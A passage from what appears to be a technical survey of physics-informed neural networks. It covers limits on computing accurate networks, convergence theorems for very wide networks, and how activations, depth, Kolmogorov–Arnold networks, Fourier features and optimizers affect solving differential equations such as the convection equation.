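These limits apply to methods that rely only on the existence of a good network. For the convection step on profiles $a\sin x+b\cos x$, a method that also uses the step's linearity needs only two training pairs.

### Answers that jump

More samples do not remove every obstacle, because a computer reads numbers only approximately. For example, it stores $1/3$ as a nearby binary fraction. The standard model of this limitation lets an algorithm read each input to within $2^{-k}$ for any $k$, and increase $k$ as it runs, but the algorithm must eventually stop and output an answer.

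Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, first circulated as *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, study problems such as reconstructing an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels. A common approach looks for an image that fits the measurements and has a small sum of absolute values. With two pixels and one measurement, the problem might be to minimize $|x_1|+|x_2|$ subject to

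$$a_1x_1+a_2x_2=1.$$

The solution uses only the pixel with the larger coefficient. It is $(1/a_1,0)$ if $a_1>a_2>0$, and $(0,1/a_2)$ if $a_2>a_1>0$.

Suppose an algorithm reads both coefficients as 1 and stops at accuracy $2^{-k}$. The true coefficients may be $1+2^{-k}$ and $1$, with a solution close to $(1,0)$, or the reverse, with a solution close to $(0,1)$. The algorithm gives the same answer in both cases, so its error is at least about 0.7 in one of them. Choosing between the two solutions by a coin toss is right half the time, and no randomised algorithm can be right more often than that in both cases. Yet for each pair of coefficients there is a network that returns the right answer, because a network can output that answer as a constant.

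The size of the jump limits the accuracy an algorithm can guarantee. If the right-hand side is 0.001 instead of 1, the answer $(0,0)$ always has an error of at most about 0.001, but no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most 0.0007.

Colbrook and colleagues show that for every whole number $K>2$ there are classes of well-conditioned problems for which accurate networks exist, but no algorithm can train one to $K$ correct digits with probability above $\tfrac12$. For the same problems, an algorithm can reach $K-1$ digits, though it may need arbitrarily large amounts of training data, and $K-2$ digits with a fixed amount. They also describe conditions, typical of magnetic resonance imaging, under which an algorithm computes accurate and stable networks. These conditions ensure that two different images with few nonzero coefficients cannot produce nearly the same measurements.

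In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) say a substantial weakness of the universal approximation theorem is that it gives little insight into whether the networks can be computed. They prove a similar barrier for training a ReLU network of fixed size to label points 0 or 1. Their training points lie almost on a line, with labels that alternate along it, and the points labelled 1 are shifted sideways by a distance $\delta$. If $\delta>0$, one neuron can fit every label by dividing the sideways coordinate by $\delta$. If $\delta=0$, the network's output must alternately rise and fall from each point to the next. A network with one hidden layer of nine neurons has at most ten straight pieces on the line, so with 30 points some piece contains three in a row, and the output is off by at least $\tfrac12$ at one of them.

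An algorithm that reads the points to within $2^{-k}$ cannot distinguish $\delta=0$ from $\delta=2^{-k}$, so it cannot reliably compute the outputs of a best network, even at the training points. For any randomised algorithm, there are training sets on which it errs by almost $\tfrac14$ with probability as close to $\tfrac12$ as we like. The theorem covers algorithms more powerful than any real computer, so local minima do not cause this failure.

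*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves a related result for shallow networks, that no algorithm can compute the weights that minimize the loss. This result is limited to the weights, while for a differential equation only the function matters. As the third section showed, very different weights can represent nearly the same function.

### How much of this applies to differential equations?

A PINN uses the equation itself, which gives more information than values of the solution at some points. For the convection equation with starting profile $\sin x$, the equation and the formula for the profile determine the solution, and we can write down the right neuron without any training.

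The sampling barrier applies again when part of the problem is known only at points, such as a measured starting profile. Convection carries a profile along unchanged, so a spike that the measurements miss is still there at $t=1$, and the lower bound for the profile also holds for the solution. Under diffusion, a missed spike has less effect. For example, if $-u''=f$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with $u=0$ at both ends, a missed spike in $f$ of height 0.01 and half-width 0.001 changes $u$ by at most 0.0000025.

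The lower bounds are also worst cases over a very large class of functions, and the solutions of a given equation form a small part of it. Grohs and Voigtlaender advise against deep learning for problems that need high accuracy everywhere, but only if nothing else is known about the function. If a function of $d$ inputs is known to have $s$ bounded derivatives, $m$ samples allow an error of order $m^{-s/d}$, so with $s=4$ and two inputs, doubling the number of samples divides the error by four. Some equations imply such bounds. Under the heat equation, a profile that starts between $-1$ and $1$ has a slope of at most $1/\sqrt{\pi t}$ at time $t$. At $t=0.1$ this limit is 1.8, so a spike of half-width 0.001 can be at most 0.0018 high.

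Inexact inputs are an obstacle only where the answer jumps as the input varies. If we misread the speed $\beta$ by $2^{-k}$, the convection solution at time $t$ changes by at most $2^{-k}t$, so we can make the error as small as we like by reading $\beta$ more precisely. Jumps can appear when we ask for the limit as $t\to\infty$. Solutions of $du/dt=u-u^3$ tend to 1 from every positive starting value and to $-1$ from every negative one, while a solution that starts at 0 stays there. An algorithm that reads the starting value approximately can compute the state at any fixed time, but it cannot compute the limit for every starting value. Grohs and Voigtlaender point out that barriers from inexact inputs apply to every kind of algorithm, not only neural networks.

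### A search that always ends

If an equation has a smooth solution and a stability estimate with known constants, there is a training method that cannot fail. The method goes through a list of all tanh networks with rational weights, which can be listed because the rational numbers can. For each network, it uses interval arithmetic, as in the seventh section, to compute guaranteed upper bounds on the residual and on the initial and boundary errors. From time to time, it returns to earlier networks with finer intervals. It stops when the stability estimate shows that some network is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution.

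The theorem on derivatives from the second section guarantees that a suitable network is on the list, so the search ends. It cannot get stuck in a local minimum, and its result comes with a proof. But even a network with ten weights, each with 100 possible values, gives $10^{20}$ candidates. A useful guarantee for gradient descent has to ensure success with far less computation than this search needs.

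### Guarantees for very wide networks

The simplest guarantee comes from the neural tangent kernel of the previous section. If its smallest eigenvalue is positive, every error pattern of a very wide network at the training points shrinks to 0. With steps of size $\eta$, a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks by the factor $1-\eta\lambda$ each step, so $\eta$ must stay below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues range from 0.001 to 1000 and $\eta=0.001$, the slowest pattern takes 4.6 million steps to fall to 1%. The guarantee covers only the loss at the training points.

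*A Complete Error Analysis of PINNs for Elliptic Equations* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the approximation, quadrature and optimization errors together. Elliptic equations, such as $-u''=f$, describe steady states in which diffusion acts in every direction. The theorem covers linear elliptic equations whose solution has $m\ge3$ continuous derivatives. The network is a weighted sum of many small tanh networks, which start with random weights and all output coefficients at 0. Each training step uses one random collocation point and one boundary point, then pulls the weights back if they have moved too far.

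The proof relies on some of the network's random starting weights being close to the right values. An approximation theorem provides a sum of small networks close to the solution. If the network being trained is a large enough sum of such small networks, several of them start near each member of the theorem's sum. Training then only has to find their output coefficients, and the loss is convex in those, so it has no false minima. But if a small network has 100 weights and each must start in the right hundredth of its range, the chance that all of them do is $10^{-200}$, so the full network would need about $10^{200}$ small networks.

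To bring the squared error down to about $\varepsilon$ with two inputs and $m=3$, the theorem requires more than $\varepsilon^{-980}$ small networks, more than $\varepsilon^{-1380}$ steps and about $\varepsilon^{-410}$ collocation points, ignoring constants. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about $10^{820}$ points. With ten derivatives instead of three, the exponent for the points falls from 410 to about 158. Jiao and colleagues describe their condition on the network's size as a worst case and say that smaller networks may be enough in practice. The proof uses a stability estimate for elliptic equations, so it does not cover the convection equation.

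Riedl, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2025), in *Global Convergence of Adjoint-Optimized Neural PDEs*, study a different use of networks, in which a network with one hidden layer supplies an unknown source term in an otherwise known equation. Training adjusts the network until the equation's solution matches given data, and computes the gradient by solving one extra linear equation, the adjoint equation, backwards in time. The main equation must be of diffusion type on a bounded region with a smooth boundary. Any nonlinear term in $u$ must have bounded first and second derivatives, which rules out the Allen–Cahn term $u-u^3$. Tanh and sine activations qualify, but ReLU does not.

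Riedl and colleagues first let the width tend to infinity and then the training time. In this limit the loss never rises, and the solution converges weakly to the data, meaning that the average of its product with any fixed function converges to the same average for the data. Weak convergence allows oscillations to persist. For example, the functions $\sin kx$ converge weakly to 0 as $k$ grows, although their root mean square stays at 0.71. Convergence is only weak because training an infinitely wide network on a whole region, instead of finitely many points, gives eigenvalues arbitrarily close to 0, so no single convergence rate holds for all error patterns.

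The learning rate must also decay, for example like $1/(1+\tau)$ at training time $\tau$. Its integral up to time $\tau$ is $\ln(1+\tau)$, which reaches 10 at about $\tau=22{,}000$ and 20 at about $\tau=485$ million. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and Riedl and colleagues note that training at finite width may reach only a local minimum.

The table sets the two theorems beside the PINNs of the earlier sections.

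| | Jiao and colleagues | Riedl and colleagues | PINNs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation | Linear, elliptic | Diffusion with a mild nonlinearity | Many kinds, including convection |
| Width | More than $\varepsilon^{-980}$ small networks | Infinite | Tens to hundreds of neurons per layer |
| Step size | 1 divided by the number of steps | Decays to 0 | Set by the optimizer |
| Training time | More than $\varepsilon^{-1380}$ steps | Infinite | Up to about a million steps |
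| Guarantee | Squared error of about $\varepsilon$, with high probability | Weak convergence to the data | None before training |

The networks in the last column are all much smaller than those in the other two columns, so their users depend on checks after training, such as the error certificates in the seventh section.

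## How much does the choice of network matter?

Almost every architecture in common use is universal, so universality is no help in choosing between them. Architectures differ in how large they must be to approximate a given solution, in which derivatives they have, and in how easily training finds good weights. The differences between them are large with a simple optimizer, but often shrink or change the ranking with a strong one. On some hard equations, though, only one of several architectures has worked.

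### ReLU and the missing derivative

The second derivative of a ReLU network is 0 almost everywhere (see the second section), so the diffusion term in a PINN for the heat equation contributes nothing to the training gradient.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Pathologies of Single-Layer PINNs*, trained networks with one hidden layer on $-u''=\sin\pi x$ with $u=0$ at both ends. For a ReLU network, the residual at each point is $-\sin\pi x$ whatever the weights are. Its gradient with respect to the weights is therefore 0, so training responds only to the two end values. The ReLU networks' relative error stayed near 100% at every width from 16 to 1,024, while tanh networks reached about 0.1%. Chaudhry attributes the ReLU failure to spectral bias, but the zero gradient is enough to explain it.

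ReLU networks can fail with the Deep Ritz method, even though its energy contains only first derivatives and finite element methods minimize the same energy with piecewise linear functions. Rowan (2025), in *On the Failure of ReLU Activation for Physics-Informed Machine Learning*, tested a ReLU network on $-u''=100\sin3\pi x$, whose solution is a sine wave of height 1.13. The network had one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and Rowan multiplied its output by $\sin\pi x$ so that it vanished at both ends. It had enough capacity, since it fitted the true solution well when trained on it directly. But 5,000 steps of Adam on the energy gave a jagged, wrong curve, while a tanh network of the same width succeeded.

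A single neuron $v(x)=\max(0,x-s)$ shows the cause. Its slope is 0 to the left of $s$ and 1 to the right, so the first part of its energy on the interval from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^1\tfrac12(v')^2dx=\tfrac12(1-s).$$

Moving the kink to the right lowers this energy at rate $\tfrac12$. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over fixed points. The slope at each point is 0 or 1, and a tiny move of the kink changes none of these values, so automatic differentiation returns a gradient of 0 instead of $-\tfrac12$. The missing part of the gradient comes from the kink, where the derivative of the slope is an infinitely narrow spike, a Dirac delta. Finite element methods avoid the problem because their kinks do not move.

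Rowan tested this explanation in three ways. Squaring the ReLU, which makes its slope continuous, gave results as good as tanh. When the ReLU network started at the fitted solution, Adam moved it back to the same poor curve. Estimating the gradients by finite differences, shifting each weight up and down by 0.001 and comparing the energies, gave a lower energy and a smoother, more accurate curve than automatic gradients did.

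Automatic differentiation gives the exact derivative of the sum that the program computes, but that sum is constant in $s$ except where it jumps. With Rowan's 250 points, the jumps are 0.004 apart. A finite difference that shifts $s$ by 0.001 in each direction therefore crosses a jump about half the time, and the resulting slopes average to the correct $-\tfrac12$. However, finite differences take 300 energy evaluations per step for a network with 150 weights. Rowan also found that the energy around the fitted solution was jagged for ReLU and smooth for squared ReLU, so correct gradients would not remove every difficulty.

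ReLU thus limits what a network can represent when the equation has second derivatives. Even when the equation has only first derivatives, ReLU limits what training finds. The convection equation is an example, because the gradient of its residual lacks the same spikes.

### Tanh, sine and the starting weights

Hosseini Dashtbayaz, Farhani and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained three-layer networks on the convection equation with $\beta=30$, using Adam and 256 collocation points. The table gives the mean absolute error, averaged over three random starts. Softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is a smooth version of ReLU.

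| Width | Tanh | Softplus | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.63 | 0.021 | 0.0095 |
| 256 | 0.57 | 0.0092 | 0.0029 |
| 1,024 | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.0014 |

The constant function 0 has an error of 0.64, so the narrow tanh networks learned almost nothing. One of the three tanh networks of width 1,024 reached 0.0011, about as good as cosine. Tanh can therefore represent the wave at that width, but training usually fails to find weights that do so.

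For an equation of order $k$, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues recommend activations whose $k$-th derivative never takes the same value twice. Sine and cosine satisfy this only near the middle of their range, where most neurons stay. The argument also requires at least as many neurons as collocation points, because the output weights then have enough freedom to make the residual zero at every point. For the convection equation, reaching zero residual is not enough, since the constant function 0 already does so.

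At speed 15, a sine network matched the exact solution and a tanh network failed. *Neural tangent kernel analysis of PINN for advection-diffusion equation* (2022) attributes this difference to the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, which fell off more slowly for the sine network, so that training corrects its rapidly oscillating errors sooner.

Sine also has better-behaved high derivatives. The slope of a tanh neuron falls below 0.01 once its input exceeds 3 in absolute value, and its higher derivatives shrink there too, while every derivative of a sine is another sine. *Computing high-order mixed derivatives in physics-informed neural networks using multi-index Bell polynomials* (2026) compares activations on 35 derivatives of order up to three. It scores each derivative by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always predicting the mean. The median score of the worst derivative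 was 0.12 for tanh and 0.71 for sine, and for tanh the worst derivative scored below 0 in four of ten runs.

The starting weights also matter, although they do not change what a network can represent. In *Learning in Sinusoidal Spaces with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2021), every ordinary PINN with one standard choice of random starting weights failed on a convection–diffusion problem, whatever its activation. Most of them succeeded with a second standard choice that gives larger weights. A sine first layer improved training with either choice.

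*Complementary, Not Cumulative* (2026) uses a common recipe for sine networks, which multiplies the first layer's input by 30 and draws that layer's weights between $-1/n$ and $1/n$ for $n$ inputs. With inputs $x$ and $t$, the starting frequencies lie between $-15$ and $15$. That range covers convection at $\beta=10$ but not at $\beta=50$, where later layers or training must supply the higher frequencies. Murari (2026), in *A Family of Adaptive Activation Functions for Mitigating Failure Modes*, adds trainable wavelets to the tanh activation and reports better accuracy than ordinary PINNs on four equations, including convection at $\beta=50$.

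### Width and depth

If training always found the best network, a wider one would never be worse. Chaudhry measured what happens in practice by fitting the law

$$\text{error}\approx A\,m^{-\alpha}\,\kappa^{\gamma},$$

where $m$ is the width and $\kappa$ the strength of the nonlinearity. Barron's rate corresponds to $\alpha=\tfrac12$, so going from 16 to 1,024 neurons should divide the error by 8. The test used three nonlinear equations besides the linear one above, seven values of $\kappa$ for each, five random starts and 25,000 steps of Adam.

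For tanh networks, $\alpha$ was $0.06\pm0.43$ on the linear equation and practically 0 on the Korteweg–de Vries equation for water waves. On the sine-Gordon equation, a wave equation with the extra term $\kappa\sin u$, it was between $-0.48$ and $-0.22$ for $\kappa$ up to 4. At $\alpha=-0.45$, the widest network's error is about 6.5 times the narrowest network's. Doubling $\kappa$ multiplied the sine-Gordon error by about 2.8 on average. However, no single pair of exponents describes the errors on that equation, because $\alpha$ was 0.94 at $\kappa=8$.

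Chaudhry concludes that optimization is the bottleneck, and the evidence supports that for Adam, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of width. For the Korteweg–de Vries equation, the fitted law puts the tanh error above one half at $\kappa=1$, so networks of every width failed and there was no approximate solution for extra width to refine. The study also used one learning rate throughout, although wide networks often need smaller steps. In the convection table above, where the cosine networks did learn the wave, making them 16 times wider divided the error by about 7, which corresponds to $\alpha\approx0.7$.

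The best depth also varies with the equation. *A Unified Benchmark of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Dzimah, Rubio Herranz and colleagues, 2026) compared depths at nearly equal numbers of weights, with ten runs each. For an equation with an oscillating coefficient, the error was 0.065% with four hidden layers and 2.4% with one. For Airy's equation, $y''=xy$, it was 38% with one layer, 0.7% with two and 19% with three.

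For the logistic equation $y'=y(1-y)$ with $y(0)=0.1$, the order reversed. The average error was 0.08% with one hidden layer and 60%, 80% and 90% with two, three and four. The standard deviations for the deeper networks, 49, 40 and 30 percentage points, are consistent with six, eight and nine runs out of ten ending near 100% error and the rest near 0%. The failed runs likely got stuck near $y=0$, which satisfies the equation exactly and misses the starting value by only 0.1, so its loss is 0.01.

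### Shallow networks with polynomial neurons

Morrow and colleagues keep a single hidden layer but put a polynomial inside each neuron:

$$u(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i\tanh\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{M}a_{ij}T_j(x)\Big).$$

Here $T_j$ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree $j$, which crosses zero $j$ times between $-1$ and $1$, so one neuron can oscillate many times, whereas an ordinary tanh neuron only rises or only falls. For any polynomial $P$ of degree $M$, $\tanh(hP)/h$ approaches $P$ as $h$ approaches 0, so one such neuron can approximate $P$ and its derivatives arbitrarily well. The architecture is therefore universal with a single neuron if the degree can grow. Computing the derivatives of the $T_j$ at the collocation points in advance also shortens training.

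As the eighth section reported, this was the only one of six architectures to recover a high-frequency sound wave in molten metal. On a strongly oscillating Allen–Cahn problem, the median error was 2.8% for polynomial neurons, 6.1% for a network with Fourier features, 11% for a plain network and 16% for a sine network. All four used a self-scaled BFGS optimizer, 64-bit arithmetic and roughly 2,000 to 4,000 weights.

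The hardest test was a vibrating tuning fork, which obeys an equation with a fourth derivative in space. For the fundamental mode, polynomial neurons reached an error of 0.0000005, while the other five architectures stayed near 100%. For the second and third modes, polynomial neurons reached errors of 0.000001 and 0.00001, but only with both the strong optimizer and 64-bit arithmetic. If either was missing, the error was 100% or more.

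Morrow and colleagues conclude that the hardest equations require a suitable architecture, a strong optimizer and high precision together. Their approximation theorem does not explain this result, because it guarantees only that good weights exist. The theorem is also pessimistic. Its proof, which goes through cubic splines, requires the degree to grow faster than the fourth power of the width for second derivatives to converge everywhere.

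### Building in the initial and boundary conditions

A network need not learn the initial and boundary conditions. Lagaris and colleagues wrote the solution in the 1990s as a function that satisfies them plus a network term that cannot disturb them. For the convection equation we can take

$$u_\theta(x,t)=\sin x+t\,N_\theta(\sin x,\cos x,t).$$

The second term vanishes at $t=0$, and the inputs $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ make the approximate solution periodic in $x$. The loss then contains only the residual, so there are no other terms to balance against it.

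This changes both what the network can represent and what training finds. The model can no longer represent the constant function 0, which has a loss of 0.5 and which failed runs approached. A wave that stands still while it fades to 0 has a mean squared residual of at least about $\beta/2$, which is 15 at $\beta=30$. The fade lasts only about $1/30$ of the time interval, so the collocation points must be dense enough to cover it. $N_\theta$ also has a harder target, $(\sin(x-\beta t)-\sin x)/t$, which has height $\beta$ near $t=0$.

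If the factor in front of the network were $t^2$ instead of $t$, the approximate solution would have zero rate of change in time at $t=0$, where the true rate is $-\beta\cos x$. The residual there would be $\beta\cos x$, however large the network.

Many studies build the initial or boundary conditions into the approximate solution without measuring the effect of doing so. *The modified Physics-Informed Hybrid Parallel Kolmogorov--Arnold and Multilayer Perceptron Architecture* (2025) builds them in for every network it compares, in all its tests, to simplify optimization.

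### Fourier features and subdomains

Fourier features replace the inputs with $\sin(2\pi Bx)$ and $\cos(2\pi Bx)$, where the rows of the matrix $B$ hold fixed frequencies. If one feature is $\sin(x-\beta t)$, the network can solve the convection equation by adjusting only its output weights, and the loss is convex in those weights. If the entries of $B$ are random with standard deviation 1, the frequencies have standard deviation $2\pi\approx6$, so a frequency of 50 is eight standard deviations away. Later layers can still produce that frequency by combining features, but training has to find the right combination.

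Features change the functions that a network of given size can represent, and they speed up the learning of whichever frequencies they contain. A richer set can lead to overfitting. *Fourier Feature Pyramids for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier tests in which evenly spaced frequencies fitted the training points better than random ones but overfitted. It counters this by shifting the grid of frequencies at random during training. Periodic inputs suit only periodic behaviour. On the Swift–Hohenberg equation, which describes the formation of patterns, Morrow and colleagues found errors of about 25% at the final time for plain networks and 100% or more for sine networks and Fourier features. They attribute the larger errors to feeding time through a sine when the pattern does not repeat.

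Domain decomposition covers the region with overlapping subdomains and gives each its own small network. The solution is $\sum_i w_i(x)\,u_i(x)$, where the window $w_i$ fades to 0 at the edge of subdomain $i$. Each network's coordinates can be rescaled separately, so it has fewer oscillations to learn. With $\beta=50$ and ten time windows of length 0.1, the phase changes by 5 radians in each window, less than one period. The time-slicing method in the eighth section solves the slices one after another, while domain decomposition trains all the networks together. *AB-PINNs* (2025) adds subdomains during training where the residual is high.

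Subdomains mainly change what training finds, and they help most when high frequency is the only difficulty. For $u'=25\pi\cos25\pi x$, Morrow and colleagues trained with Adam and got an error of 78% with a plain network and 0.7% with subdomains. Sine networks and Fourier features did about as well as subdomains. But on the strongly oscillating Allen–Cahn problem, subdomains gave the worst error of all, 73%. On the tuning fork problem, each training step took more than 40 times as long with subdomains as with a plain network.

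### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In an ordinary network each connection multiplies by a number and each neuron applies a fixed activation. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies its own adjustable function of one variable, and each neuron only adds:

$$x_j^{(i+1)}=\sum_k\phi^{(i)}_{j,k}\big(x_k^{(i)}\big).$$

The functions $\phi$ in a Kolmogorov–Arnold network are usually splines, which are smoothly joined polynomial pieces. The network is named after Kolmogorov's theorem that every continuous function of several variables can be built from additions and continuous functions of one variable. One hidden neuron is enough to represent the solution of the convection equation, with $x$ and $-\beta t$ on its two incoming connections and a sine on the outgoing one. But a spline must approximate that sine over the whole range of $x-\beta t$, about nine periods at $\beta=50$,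 so the number of pieces needed grows with $\beta$.

*Training Deep Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) points out that a KAN has about $D$ times as many weights as an ordinary network of the same depth and width, where $D$ is the number of basis functions per connection, so comparisons should match the number of weights. Dzimah and colleagues compared the two kinds at matched sizes of roughly 100 to 700 weights, training both identically with Adam. KANs had lower errors on all nine equations, by a factor of about 2 for the heat equation and 40 for the logistic equation, and their results varied far less between runs.

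The advantage depends on the optimizer. Morrow and colleagues compared six architectures on an easier Allen–Cahn problem in 64-bit arithmetic. All runs began with Adam. The table gives median relative errors over five random starts.

| Network | Weights | Adam only | Then SOAP | Then self-scaled BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3,296 | 0.050 | 0.0065 | 0.0000080 |
| Sine | 3,296 | 0.0096 | 0.0018 | 0.0000098 |
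| Fourier features | 3,232 | 0.014 | 0.0052 | 0.0000040 |
| Subdomains | 3,968 | 0.014 | 0.0046 | 0.000031 |
| KAN | 3,448 | 0.010 | 0.0092 | 0.0019 |
| Polynomial neurons | 3,000 | 0.0030 | 0.00069 | 0.000011 |

With Adam alone, the plain network came last and the KAN was five times as accurate, in line with the results of Dzimah and colleagues. With self-scaled BFGS, the plain network came second and was over 200 times as accurate as the KAN. The KAN's advantage in these tests therefore came from Adam finding a more accurate solution with it than with the plain network. On the tuning fork, each training step took about eight times as long with the KAN.

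### The network and the rest of the training

Comparing architectures under one weak training method can therefore mislead. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Fourier Features and Attention-Driven Decoding* (2025) reports errors of 0.66 and 0.75, on two measures, for a plain network on the convection equation, after 100 trials to tune its width and depth. A transformer, an architecture built on attention between inputs, reached 0.015 and 0.018 with Fourier features and nearly five times as many weights. But as the eighth section describes, switching to 64-bit arithmetic was enough to bring a plain network's error down to 0.7% at $\beta=50$, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference in capacity.

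von Bargen, Ebrahimy and Römer (2026), in *PINNeval*, argue that a fair test of one component needs competitive choices for all the others. On nine equations, they compared PirateNet, a larger specialized architecture, with a plain network of depth 5 and width 64 that had Fourier features. PirateNet trained with SOAP in 32-bit arithmetic. The plain network used SOAP and then a self-scaled Broyden method in 64-bit.

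The plain network had the lower median error on all nine problems, though on one, a fluid instability, the two networks were practically equal. On the wave equation, its error was 0.0000002 after 5 minutes, against 0.00003 after 111 minutes for the other network. On the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, its error was 0.7% after 70 minutes, against 4.5% after 18 hours.

Because the two methods differ in several ways, von Bargen and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. With SOAP alone, replacing PirateNet with the plain network mostly raised the error. Higher precision alone made no measurable difference. Adding the second optimizer to the same plain network at the same precision cut the error by a factor of up to 17,000. So PirateNet helped when SOAP was used alone, but the plain network already had the capacity to reach the lower error.

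### Matching the network to the solution

Before training, we often know something about the solution, and that is a better basis for choosing a network than any universal approximation theorem.

The activation must first be smooth enough, with as many continuous derivatives as the equation uses and one more for the gradients used in training. A solution with a shock needs a weak form of the equation, whatever the activation. The network need not be able to represent the solution exactly. Morrow and colleagues tried a fourth-order equation with the solution $\cos3\pi x+x^3+x-1$, which no sine network equals, and a sine network still came within about two parts in 100 million.

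Next, if we can estimate the solution's frequencies from the equation's coefficients or a coarse conventional solution, we can put them into the features or the starting weights, or choose subdomains that each contain only a few oscillations. For a time-stepped network, small weight changes should also produce the change the equation requires, as discussed in the fourth section.

Building a symmetry of the equation into the network can remove most of the difficulty. Every profile that moves at speed $\beta$ satisfies the convection equation, so we can give the network the single input $x-\beta t$. The residual is then zero everywhere for any weights, and training reduces to ordinary curve fitting of $\sin x$ at $t=0$. With $\sin(x-\beta t)$ and $\cos(x-\beta t)$ as inputs, the fit is also periodic and stays equally good at every later time.

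A wrong assumption does as much harm. If we build in the speed 29 when the true speed is 30, a network that fits the starting profile exactly must equal $\sin(x-29t)$. Its largest error at $t=1$ is about 0.96, by the formula in the third section. Neither a larger network nor a better optimizer can reduce this error without worsening the fit at the start.
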